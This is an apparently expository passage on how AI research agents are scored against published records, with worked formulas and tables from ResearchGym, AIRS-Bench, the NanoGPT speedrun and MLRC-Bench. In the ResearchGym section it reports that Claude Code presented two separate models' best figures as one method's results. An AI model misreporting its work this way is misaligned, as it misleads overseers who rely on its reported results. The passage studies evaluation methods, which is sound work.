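MLGym has no human score to compare agents with, but for many research problems the best published result can serve as one. Three projects from 2026 use such records as the upper reference. ResearchGym and AIRS-Bench take them from research papers, and the third project uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

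A published record is easier to obtain than a solution commissioned from an expert, and an agent would often have to beat it to contribute anything new. But a record doesn't set the zero point of the scale, and the three projects chose very different ones. ResearchGym subtracts no baseline, AIRS-Bench starts from the worst run of any agent, and the speedrun experiment starts from a well-tuned training script.

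### ResearchGym: five papers without their methods

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) turned five papers from 2025 conferences into tasks. They started with 1,387 papers that four leading conferences had highlighted, used GPT-5 and simple filters to narrow these to 90, and picked the final five by hand. They removed the new method from each paper's code but kept the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones. When they restored the original methods, they reproduced the published scores with only small deviations, so those scores are reachable in this setup.

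The five tasks have 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the same method on another dataset. One sub-task per task is the primary one, and its score is the share of the top score:

Normalized performance = agent's score / published score

In the main experiment, GPT-5 ran in a simple scaffold three times per task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It could search the web only for material from before October 2024, and the team blocked 160 addresses related to the papers.

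The table compares GPT-5's best results with those of the strongest older method in the starter code (the starter baseline) and with the published results. The last three columns are calculated from the raw scores. CPD (A) and CPD (Z) are two versions of a score for how well a method identifies the data points behind a model's prediction.

| Task | Metric | Best of three runs | Starter baseline | Published result | Agent's share | Baseline's share | Gap closed |
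|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Final accuracy | 80.42 | 86.75 | 88.01 | 0.91 | 0.99 | −502% |
| Continual learning | Accuracy during learning | 86.02 | 91.72 | 92.54 | 0.93 | 0.99 | −695% |
| Materials-science text | Macro-F1 | 41.85 | 84.40 | 85.35 | 0.49 | 0.99 | −4,479% |
| Materials-science text | Micro-F1 | 42.25 | 83.50 | 84.90 | 0.50 | 0.98 | −2,946% |
| Image and text retrieval | Image-to-text recall | 58.95 | 60.65 | 63.35 | 0.93 | 0.96 | −63% |
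| Image and text retrieval | Text-to-image recall | 70.00 | 69.90 | 70.30 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 25% |
| Explaining time series | CPD (A) | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 940% |
| Explaining time series | CPD (Z) | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.87 | 0.95 | −166% |
| Reinforcement learning | Average return | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 | 0.34 | 0.83 | −281% |

In continual learning, a model has to learn new classes of images without forgetting the old ones. The agent's best run came close to the published scores, reaching 0.91 and 0.93 of them, but did worse than the unchanged baseline, which reaches 0.99. The agent ended with 80.4% accuracy, down from the 86.8% that its starting code would have given.

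Scores like this are possible because the papers improved only slightly on the older methods. On four of the five tasks, the baseline's metrics average between 0.96 and 0.99 of the published score, so even a score of 0.95 is worse than the baseline. Over all five tasks, GPT-5's best runs average 0.76 and its typical runs average 0.39, while an agent that submitted every baseline unchanged would average 0.95.

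Other agents scored higher but still fell short of the unchanged baseline. On continual learning, where the baseline gets 0.988, Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold reached 0.985 and GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's Codex scaffold reached 0.979. Codex also reached 0.966 on the retrieval task, where the baseline gets 0.976.

Garikaparthi and colleagues point out this problem and also report how often a run beats the baseline. GPT-5 did so in 1 of 15 runs. This count gives a much clearer picture than the normalized scores, three of which are above 0.9 for the agent's best runs.

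The one successful run was on explaining time series. Its normalized score of 1.07 and its 11.5% gain over the baseline are both averages of two very different results. The agent beat both the baseline (by 31%) and the published result on CPD (A), but fell 8% below the baseline on CPD (Z). Whether it found a better method therefore depends on how much each version of CPD matters. Its method differs from the one in the paper, and the team considers the two complementary.

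Gap closed would show the losses, but averaging it across these tasks works badly. On CPD (A), the published method and the baseline are only 0.015 apart, about the same as the baseline's standard deviation of 0.013 between runs, so a moderate improvement becomes 940%. On the materials-science task, a score of half the baseline becomes −4,479%, and that one failure would mostly determine the average.

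The agent's results also varied widely between runs. On continual learning, its accuracy averaged 31% over three runs, although the best reached 80%. It completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results.

To find out whether the agent lacked ideas, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it a short description of the withheld method's core idea. The agent still didn't beat the baseline on any task. In reinforcement learning, it understood that it had to train a generator of artificial experience, but the generator never produced any data. It scored 71, against the baseline's 3,395.

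They conclude that carrying out an idea is a bigger obstacle than finding one. The evidence mostly supports this, although the hints may have helped more than the conclusion suggests. Runs with a hint averaged 0.53, compared with 0.39 for ordinary runs, and the score on the materials-science task rose to 0.83.

The agent's own ideas were also repetitive. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, every method combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing important parameters, though the methods had different names.

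A reported score can also combine results that no single method achieves. In one retrieval run, Claude Code trained two versions of its model. One found the right text for 79.0% of images and the other found the right image for 79.3% of texts, but each scored 0.1% in the opposite direction. Claude Code reported the two high figures as the results of one method, and the team discarded them.

### AIRS-Bench: distance to a perfect score

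*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri et al., 2026) compares agents with the best published results on 20 tasks from 17 papers. The tasks include answering questions, writing code, forecasting and predicting molecular properties. Agents receive the data and the scoring script but no working solution, so the benchmark has no starter baseline to use as the zero point. Instead, it scores the worst valid result from any run by any agent as 0.

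The normalized score of a result *s* is

NS = (φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_record) − φ(s_min))

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

Here s_min is the worst observed result, s_record is the published record, and s_opt is the best score possible, such as 1 for accuracy or 0 for prediction error. The function φ measures how close a result is to s_opt and rises by 1 each time the remaining distance shrinks tenfold, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. Runs that fail to produce a valid result score 0, the same as the worst valid run.

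One of the tasks is SVAMP, a set of short math word problems. The record is an accuracy of 0.942, and a perfect score is 1. Lupidi and colleagues don't publish the worst observed results, but their file for this task estimates the worst possible score as 0. With that value as s_min, an agent with 80% accuracy scores as follows:

1. The worst result is at a distance of 1 from perfect, so φ = −log₁₀ 1 = 0.
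2. The record is at a distance of 0.058, so φ = −log₁₀ 0.058 = 1.237.
3. The agent is at a distance of 0.2, so φ = −log₁₀ 0.2 = 0.699.
4. Its normalized score is 0.699 / 1.237 = 0.57.

Without the transform, the same formula gives 0.8 / 0.942 = 0.85. The table extends the comparison to other accuracies.

| Accuracy | With the transform | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
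| 90% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 94.2% (record) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 1.37 | 1.04 |
| 99% | 1.62 | 1.05 |
| 100% | No finite score | 1.06 |

As in the invented image-labeling task, the transform lowers scores below the record and raises those above it. An agent that gets half of the problems right halves the errors, while the record cuts them by a factor of 17, so on a logarithmic scale the agent has covered only a quarter of the distance to the record. A perfect result would have no finite score, because it leaves zero errors and the logarithm of zero is infinite.

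With a worst result of 0, the right-hand column is simply the share of the top score, as in ResearchGym.

Lupidi and colleagues publish task averages with and without the transform. The mean over all agents and tasks is 0.21 with it and 0.33 without it. The effect is small on some tasks and very large on others:

| Task | With the transform | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentence pairs (SICK) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
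| Predicting a molecule's spatial extent | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Predicting a molecule's internal energy | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Forecasting web traffic | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Math word problems (SVAMP) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The sentence task is the easiest of the 20 with the transform and only the sixth easiest without it. The tasks whose ranks change most are scored by prediction error. Unlike accuracy, which can't fall below zero, error has no worst possible value, so a single terrible run can make all the others look good.

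Suppose the record on a forecasting task is an error of 0.1 and the worst run has an error of 100. Without the transform, an agent with an error of 1 scores 0.991, although its error is ten times the record. An agent with an error of 0.2 scores almost the same, 0.999. With the transform, they score 0.67 and 0.90.

Scores still depend on the worst run after the transform. If the worst error had been 10 instead of 100, the agent with an error of 1 would have scored 0.50 instead of 0.67. As in MLGym, one agent's bad result can therefore raise another agent's score.

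### Four records out of 20

Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of a language model and a scaffold, with at least ten runs per task. Each run had 24 hours and one H200 GPU. The best agent averaged 0.40. It used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a scaffold that keeps trying to improve its best solution so far. With only one attempt at a solution, the same model averaged 0.16.

Much of the shortfall comes from runs without a valid submission. Only a little over half of all runs produced one, and even the best agent had none in 20% of its runs. If those failures were spread evenly over the tasks, its valid runs scored about 0.5 on average.

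At least one run beat the published record on four of the 20 tasks:

| Task | Record | Best agent result | Record's method | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentence pairs (accuracy) | 0.905 | 0.931 | One fine-tuned language model | Two newer or larger models, with a third model to combine them |
| Rating sentence similarity (correlation) | 0.85 | 0.89 | One fine-tuned model with a new training objective | Weighted average of three models |
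| Resolving ambiguous references (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.88 | Large model from 2020 | Standard fine-tuning of a model from 2021 |
| Forecasting ride-share data (error, lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | General forecasting model, not trained on this dataset | Model trained on this dataset |

These are real improvements on the published numbers, but they don't require much invention. On the first task, the record came from ordinary fine-tuning of a single model, and the agent gained 2.6 percentage points by combining several. On the last task, the agent used training data that the record's model didn't have. If the worst run on the first task got everything wrong, the agent's result would score 1.14 with the transform and 1.03 without it.

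Some records are much harder to reach for reasons that have little to do with research ability. The SVAMP record comes from GPT-4 with a special prompt. The agents had to build a solver themselves, and the newest pretrained model stored for them dated from 2021, although they could download others. Their average score of 0.01 on this task is at least partly due to that difference in starting materials.

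Only 1.58% of the results beat a record, so that was also rare. Lupidi and colleagues also entered the records as an extra player in an Elo ranking. The records were rated 1,674 and the best agent 1,146, so the agent would be expected to win about one comparison in 20 against them.

None of the tested models was among the strongest available even when the paper appeared in February 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents could do on these tasks.

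### The NanoGPT speedrun: 81.7% of the way to the record

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest run by Keller Jordan, competitors train the same small language model, with 124 million parameters, on the same text. In the track relevant here, the goal is to bring the loss, a measure of prediction error on unseen text, down to 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. Time doesn't count, so a method that needs fewer steps can win even if it takes longer. Competitors may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters after each batch of text), the parameters' starting values and settings such as the learning rate.

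Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs by agents built on 18 models. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned training script and were told that a better method existed, but not what it was.

Training results vary with the random seed, so a lucky run could look like progress. To claim a record, an agent therefore had to train the model eight times on fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859, slightly under the target. A method that only matched the target would pass by chance about one time in a thousand.

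The starting script needs 3,290 steps to pass this test, and the human record is 2,600. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726:

Gap closed = (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

The contest's own leaderboard lists the same starting script at 3,250 steps. With that baseline, Fable 5 has closed 524 / 650, or 80.6%, of the gap. Measured without a baseline, Fable 5 needs 126 more steps than the record, or 4.8% more. That figure makes Fable 5 seem closer to the record than a gap closure of 81.7% does, but even the starting script needs only 26.5% more steps than the record.

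Both percentages of the gap combine step counts from two tests. The starting script's 3,290 steps and Fable 5's 2,726 come from Prime Intellect's test, while the starting script's 3,250 and the human record of 2,600 come from the contest. The starting script needed 40 more steps to pass Prime Intellect's test. If the human record did too, it would be 2,640, and Fable 5 would have closed 86.8% of the gap. The record was still uncertain in August because the contest had not yet accepted the submission claiming it.

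### The spread over models

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best result for every model. The table shows a selection of these results, and the other versions of the score are calculated from the step counts. Kimi K3 ran in two scaffolds, and the table shows its better result.

| Model | Steps | Gap closed | Gap closed from 3,250 | Steps above the record | Gap closed after 24 hours | Length of run (days) |
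|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 80.6% | 4.8% | 40.6% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 50.8% | 12.3% | 35.5% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 49.2% | 12.7% | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 35.7% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 32.0% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,058 | 33.6% | 29.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% | 3.4 |
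| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 22.3% | 19.4% | 24.6% | 2.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,150 | 20.3% | 15.4% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 2.5% | 24.4% | 8.1% | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 1.5% | 24.6% | 7.2% | 1.6 |

The median for the 18 models with a result is 24.6%, so Fable 5 is far from typical. Its score is nearly the same with either baseline, but Kimi K2.7's is nearly four fifths lower with one than with the other.

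Run length explains part of the spread. Fable 5 worked for 8.7 days, three times as long as Opus 5, and half of its progress came after the first day. The shortest runs in the full list ended after 0.6 days. Prime Intellect also compared the models' best runs at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of output, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons. But after 24 hours they were only 35 steps apart, less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model at that point.

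The results also come from selected runs. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued only the best one, and only if it looked promising. If results are normally distributed, the best of three runs will be about 40 steps ahead of an average run, or 6 percentage points of the gap. That advantage makes little difference to Fable 5's score, but it is most of what GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 achieved.

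Even so, the large differences are probably real. Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of Opus 5 and about 500 ahead of the weakest models, far more than selection or chance would explain. It is unclear how much of its lead over Opus 5 would remain if both had run for nearly nine days.

### No fundamentally new method

According to Prime Intellect, none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The changes that worked resemble published methods, such as better ways of scaling each update, a learning rate that stays high for longer, and averaging the model's parameters near the end of training. Almost all the models found similar ideas.

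The models differed more in how well they tested those ideas. Weaker ones dropped an approach after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the method, and removed parts that no longer helped. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together.

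Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the measurement noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. These runs tended to rank near the top. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating an experiment with the same seed changes the result, but much less than switching seeds does. It could therefore detect smaller differences between two methods with the same amount of compute by comparing them on one seed.

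An earlier experiment tested novelty more directly. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes about 10,000 training runs by agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents could read other people's contest submissions. In one phase, they had to check that each idea was new before trying it, and none of the ideas that passed this check improved on the baseline.

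The same agents did much better when they could build on existing work. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. But the agents needed new human submissions to keep improving. By August, the claimed human record had fallen to 2,600, so 2,930 steps would have closed only 52% of the gap from the 3,290-step baseline.

Removing internet access in August tested whether agents could make progress without those submissions. Fable 5 did, beating Opus 4.7's May record of 2,930 steps by 204. But it may have known some of the techniques from its training data, and Prime Intellect notes that the models' different knowledge cutoffs gave them access to different papers. The company doesn't know whether the lack of new methods is a real limit of the models or a result of the contest, which rewards many small improvements to a familiar recipe.

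## The same MLRC-Bench runs under different formulas

The best agent on MLRC-Bench closed 9.3% of the gap between the baselines and the winning competition entries. It also improved on the baselines by 25% and reached 40% of the winners' scores. For each model and task, Zhang and colleagues published the percentage of the gap closed and the percentage gain over baseline, along with each winner's gain over baseline. The other scores can be calculated from these numbers.

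### One agent under five formulas

On rainfall prediction, Gemini-exp-1206 scored 91.4% above the baseline and the competition's winner scored 212.0% above it. If the baseline's score counts as 1, Gemini's is 1.914 and the winner's is 3.120. The formulas then give:

- Gain over baseline = 1.914 − 1 = 91.4%
- Gap closed = (1.914 − 1) / (3.120 − 1) = 43.1%
- Share of the top score = 1.914 / 3.120 = 61.3%
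- The untouched baseline's share of the top score = 1 / 3.120 = 32.1%
- Gap closed on a logarithmic scale = log 1.914 / log 3.120 = 57.1%

The table repeats this for all seven tasks. The first three percentage columns are published figures, and the last three are calculated from them.

| Task | Gemini's gain (published) | Winner's gain (published) | Gap closed (published) | Share of the top score (calculated) | Baseline's share (calculated) | Gap closed, log scale (calculated) |
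|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 91.4 | 212.0 | 43.1 | 61.3 | 32.1 | 57.1 |
| Backdoor triggers | 80.4 | 621.3 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 13.9 | 29.9 |
| Unlearning | 3.5 | 61.9 | 5.6 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 7.1 |
| LLM merging | 3.4 | 68.2 | 5.0 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 6.4 |
| Product recommendation | 0.6 | 412.6 | 0.1 | 19.6 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Action localization | −1.3 | 284.6 | −0.5 | 25.7 | 26.0 | −1.0 |
| Meta-learning | −3.2 | 304.5 | −1.1 | 23.9 | 24.7 | −2.3 |
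| Mean | 25.0 | 280.7 | 9.3 | 40.1 | 33.9 | 13.9 |

The 40% figure is the highest, but the baseline, which is the unchanged starter code, accounts for 34 of its 40 points. Gemini's highest share of the winner's score is on unlearning, where the baseline was already at 62% and Gemini closed only 5.6% of the gap. On product recommendation, action localization and meta-learning, Gemini's share is within one point of the baseline's.

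The mean gain of 25.0% looks respectable until one sees that the winners gained 280.7%.

The logarithmic scale raises Gemini's mean from 9.3% to 13.9%. It lowered the result in the invented image-labeling task because that example took the logarithm of the error, whereas here higher scores are better. On a logarithmic scale, the first doubling of a score counts as much as the second. This helps an agent that has made some progress on a task where the winner is far ahead, such as backdoor triggers, where the winner's score is seven times the baseline's. Doubling a weak score is probably worth as much as doubling a good one on some tasks but not on others, so 13.9% is no more correct than 9.3%.

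A pass/fail count is the harshest measure. No model, including Gemini, matched the winner on any of the seven tasks. The best of the 35 results was on rainfall, where GPT-4o closed 47.5% of the gap. A logarithmic scale would not change the pass/fail count.

### How Claude moves from last to first

The choice of formula changes how large an agent's shortfall looks and can also change the order of several agents. The first two rows of this table are published figures, and the rest are calculated. All figures except the ranks are percentages.

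| Measure | Gemini-exp-1206 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap closed | 9.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.2 | −5.2 |
| Mean gain over baseline | 25.0 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 11.5 | 31.9 |
| Mean share of the top score | 40.1 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 36.8 | 35.3 |
| Mean gap closed, log scale | 13.9 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | −13.2 |
| Mean gap closed, negative scores set to 0 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
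| Mean gap closed without rainfall | 3.7 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.7 | −8.5 |
| Median gap closed | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Interquartile mean of gap closed | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Claude is last by mean gap closed and first by mean gain over baseline. The reason is a simple relation between the two formulas:

Gain over baseline = gap closed × winner's gain over baseline

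Averaging gains is therefore the same as averaging the share of the gap closed, with each task weighted by the winner's gain. The winner gained 621.3% on backdoor triggers and 61.9% on unlearning, so closing one percentage point of the gap counts about ten times as much on backdoor triggers. Claude did best on that task and worst on unlearning.

The next table shows how far Claude was ahead of Gemini on each task, in percentage points.

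| Task | By gap closed | By gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggers | +27.0 | +167.5 |
| Product recommendation | +2.9 | +11.7 |
| Action localization | +1.3 | +3.5 |
| LLM merging | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta-learning | −3.8 | −11.7 |
| Rainfall | −28.5 | −60.4 |
| Unlearning | −100.3 | −62.1 |
| Mean | −14.5 | +6.9 |

Both weightings are hard to defend in this case. With gain over baseline, one success on a task with a very weak baseline can outweigh all other results. The backdoor triggers task, for example, accounts for 84% of Claude's positive gains.

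Gap closed has the opposite weakness, because it magnifies failures on tasks where the winner gained little. A method that scored zero would get −162% on unlearning but only −16% on backdoor triggers, where the baseline is already close to zero. Claude failed on unlearning, the task where a failure can lower the score most.

Even the order of the calculation matters. Dividing each of Claude's gains by the winner's gain and then averaging gives −5.2%, while dividing its mean gain by the winners' mean gain gives 11.4% (31.9 / 280.7). Either number could be described as "the share of the human improvement that Claude achieved". For Gemini, the two orders give 9.3% and 8.9%, so someone who checked only the top model would not notice the problem.

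Gemini comes first in every row except the gain over baseline, so its first place doesn't depend much on the formula, but the size of its lead does. On the mean share of the top score, only five points separate the best model from the worst, because every model gets credit for the same baseline.

### Setting negative scores to zero

One bad task can't sink an agent if negative scores count as zero. *DSBench* (2024), a benchmark of data science tasks, uses this rule for its 74 Kaggle competitions. Its "relative performance gap" is

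RPG = average over competitions of max((p − b) / (g − b), 0)

where p is the agent's score, b the baseline's and g the highest score for the competition. Despite the name, a higher value is better, since the metric measures the part of the gap that the agent has closed. The baseline is the competition's original submission file, according to *DatawiseAgent* (2025), which reuses the tasks.

The floor lifts Claude from last place to second on MLRC-Bench, at 9.0% against Gemini's 9.5%. Most of the change comes from the unlearning task. If Claude had submitted the starter code on that task, its mean would have been 8.3% even without the floor. GPT-4o rises from 5.4% to 8.7% for the same reason. Gemini's mean hardly changes because its two negative scores were close to zero.

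A floor of zero is reasonable if someone checks the result before using it, because a researcher whose method turns out worse than the baseline would go back to the baseline, however bad the method was. MLRC-Bench does check results with its development data, but Claude's unlearning code passed in at least one trial. A user who trusted that check would have ended up with a much worse model, and the floored score doesn't show this.

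The floor also turns random variation into apparent progress. Suppose an agent's changes have no real effect, and chance moves its score up by 10% of the gap on half of the tasks and down by 10% on the other half. The plain mean is 0%, but the floored mean is 5%. Several MLRC-Bench results are within a few points of zero, so some of the floored means are probably slightly inflated in this way.

Finally, a floor makes a crash equal to a working program that only matches the baseline. In DSBench, this seems to account for most of the differences between models. The scaffold AutoGen scored 45.5% with GPT-4, 34.7% with GPT-4o and 11.2% with GPT-4o mini, which look like three very different levels of skill. But the three produced a working submission on 88%, 72% and 23% of the competitions. If the failed ones counted as zero, the averages over the completed ones were 52%, 49% and 49%. The models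 differed mainly in how often they finished. (They may have finished different competitions, so their solutions weren't necessarily equally good.)

DSBench also reports 65.0% for people. This figure comes from running contestants' published code for the 22 competitions where it still worked. The agents' averages cover all 74 competitions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Capping scores at 100%

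A cap gives an agent that beats the upper reference the same score as one that only matches it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend a capped measure called the "optimality gap", the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, with no credit for anything above 1. They consider it suitable when the goal is to match the reference and further improvement isn't very important.

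A cap changes nothing on MLRC-Bench because no score comes near 100%. Gemini's optimality gap is therefore 100% minus its mean, or 90.7%. The bounds of −1 and 1 in *AgentHPOBench* would not change any result either, since Claude's −94.7% is just inside them.

The cap becomes useful once agents start to beat people. In the RE-Bench example above, an average of 1.27 could come from scoring 1.27 on each of five tasks, or from scoring 2.5 on two and 0.45 on three. With a cap, the first agent averages 1.00 and the second 0.67, because the second agent's high scores no longer offset the three tasks on which it is behind. However, an agent that only matches the expert on every task gets the same capped average as one that scores twice as high.

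According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, some Atari researchers apply both limits at once because they think this better describes general performance. The mean then measures how much of the task of surpassing people a program has completed. This suits a field where programs beat people on many games and researchers are interested in the rest. On MLRC-Bench, applying both limits would give the same scores as applying only the floor.

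### Mean, median and interquartile mean

A mean over tasks depends heavily on a few extreme results. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) objected to averaging the results of classifiers, programs that sort data into classes, because excellent performance on one data set can make up for poor performance overall, and one total failure can outweigh fair results on most others. MLRC-Bench has an example of each. Without the rainfall task, Gemini's mean falls from 9.3% to 3.7%. Without the unlearning task, Claude's rises from −5.2% to 9.7%.

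More tasks don't necessarily fix this. DeltaML-Bench has 48 tasks from research papers and averages the gain over baseline, with a floor at zero. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) tested two models with two scaffolds and two time limits. Across these eight combinations, the five tasks with the largest gains accounted for 58.0% to 97.8% of the total improvement, and the median gain was zero in six. GPT-5 with the better scaffold averaged a gain of about 10%, but Moukpe and colleagues warn against reading such a mean as the typical gain on a task.

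The median avoids the problem by using only the middle result. On MLRC-Bench, the median is 5.0% for Gemini, 3.0% for Claude, and below 1% for the other three models. It describes the typical task better than the mean because most models made almost no progress on most tasks.

But the median depends little on the size of the other scores. Gemini's median of 5.0% is its result on LLM merging, and it would be the same if Gemini had matched the winner on rainfall. Claude's 3.0% would be the same if its unlearning score had been −5% or −500%. GPT-4o has the best rainfall result, but its median is 0.6%.

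*The Reactor* (2017), a paper on a game-playing program, found the same weakness in the median of human-normalized Atari scores. Medians were typically between 1 and 2.5, so a program got the same median whether it scored 0 or 2,500 points on the very hard Montezuma's Revenge. Both scores were below human level and therefore in the lower half. The paper also reported each program's mean rank across the games. On MLRC-Bench, Gemini and Claude have almost the same mean rank, 2.4 and 2.6, because rank doesn't measure how far behind Claude was when it came last on unlearning.

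*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* points out that developers can also raise the median by tuning their settings for the few games near the middle, even if the mean stays poor.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so extreme results have no influence but half of the data is still used. In their tests, it needed far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. However, zero scores on almost half of the tasks can leave a median unchanged but severely lower the interquartile mean.

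Their version pools every run on every task. With 26 games and ten runs each, for example, it averages 130 of 260 scores. MLRC-Bench's tables contain only seven scores per model, so a quarter is 1.75 scores. For Gemini, this removes the lowest and the highest score completely and leaves the next ones with a weight of one quarter:

(0.25 × −0.5 + 0.1 + 5.0 + 5.6 + 0.25 × 12.9) / 3.5 = 3.9%

Claude gets 3.2% by the same calculation. The difference between them shrinks from 14.5 points to less than one, since unlearning drops out.

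The interquartile mean may discard the results that matter. For Gemini, it discards rainfall and most of backdoor triggers, the only two tasks where the agent made substantial progress. For Claude, it discards the best success and the worst failure. That makes sense if these results are flukes, but one score per task isn't enough to tell a fluke from a real strength. Agarwal and colleagues consider the best choice of summary an open question, and they found that the ranking of leading Atari programs also depended on the measure.

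### What seven tasks can support

Agarwal and colleagues mainly object that researchers publish such averages without indicating their uncertainty. They ran five Atari programs 100 times each on 26 games, then drew small samples from these runs to simulate having done only a few. The medians varied so much that estimating them precisely took 50 to 100 runs per game, while most published comparisons used three to five.

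Their remedy is a bootstrap interval. For each task, they randomly draw a new set of runs from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and then recalculate the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. These intervals worked well with ten runs per task but were too narrow with three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends bootstrap intervals for comparing results across tasks.

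The published MLRC-Bench tables don't allow this calculation because they contain only the best of eight trials, and a best-of-eight score can't stand in for an average. Agarwal and colleagues describe a program, CURL, that seemed better than an older one, DER, partly because CURL's developers had reported maximum scores. When DER's maximum scores were used too, they were far higher than CURL's.

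Resampling the tasks gives an estimate of how much the average depends on which seven competitions are in the benchmark. Moukpe and colleagues do this for DeltaML-Bench, resampling tasks instead of runs. The same method applied to Gemini's seven scores gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 22% around the mean of 9.3%. The upper end comes from samples that include the rainfall task three times. If other tasks had a similar spread of scores, narrowing the margin to three percentage points either way would take about 100 tasks.

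Even this wide interval is probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 pass/fail questions and found that intervals from both the standard formula and the bootstrap contained the true value less often than they should. The seven competitions are also not a random sample of research problems, because Zhang and colleagues chose them for being recent, difficult and reproducible.

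The standard formula fails for the count of winners matched, because 0 successes in 7 tasks gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent were certain to fail on any further task. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 35%, so the result is compatible with an agent that would match the winner in one out of every three or four competitions.

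Rankings of the models are on weaker ground still. Demšar warns that the usual t-test is unsafe with fewer than about 30 data sets unless the differences are normally distributed, and recommends the signed-ranks test instead. For two models, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between the models on each task and drop a single tie.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring which model was ahead.
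3. Add up the ranks of the tasks that each model won.

Gemini and Claude tie on LLM merging. Of the other six tasks, Gemini won those ranked 3, 5 and 6, for a total of 14, and Claude won those ranked 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 7. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 56% of the time. None of the ten possible pairs of models differs significantly at the 5% level. Gemini and o3-mini come closest, at 6%.

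With seven tasks, the test could hardly have found more differences. A model that beat another on all seven would get a p-value of 1.6%, below the usual 5% threshold. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that many comparisons at once call for a stricter threshold. One standard correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For ten pairs, the threshold becomes 0.5%, which no result on seven tasks can reach, however large the differences.

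Benchmarks with more tasks have the same problem when agents' scores are close. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares seven agents on 18 research tasks with three runs each. The margins between the leading agents are small compared with the standard error between runs.

Gemini still ranks first by mean gap closed when any single task is left out. Without the unlearning task, though, it leads Claude by only 0.2 points, too small a lead to show that it is the better researcher. There is much stronger evidence that the agents fell short of the winners in these seven competitions. All 35 results closed less than half of the gap, and 23 closed 5% or less.

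## What the baseline and the human reference stand for

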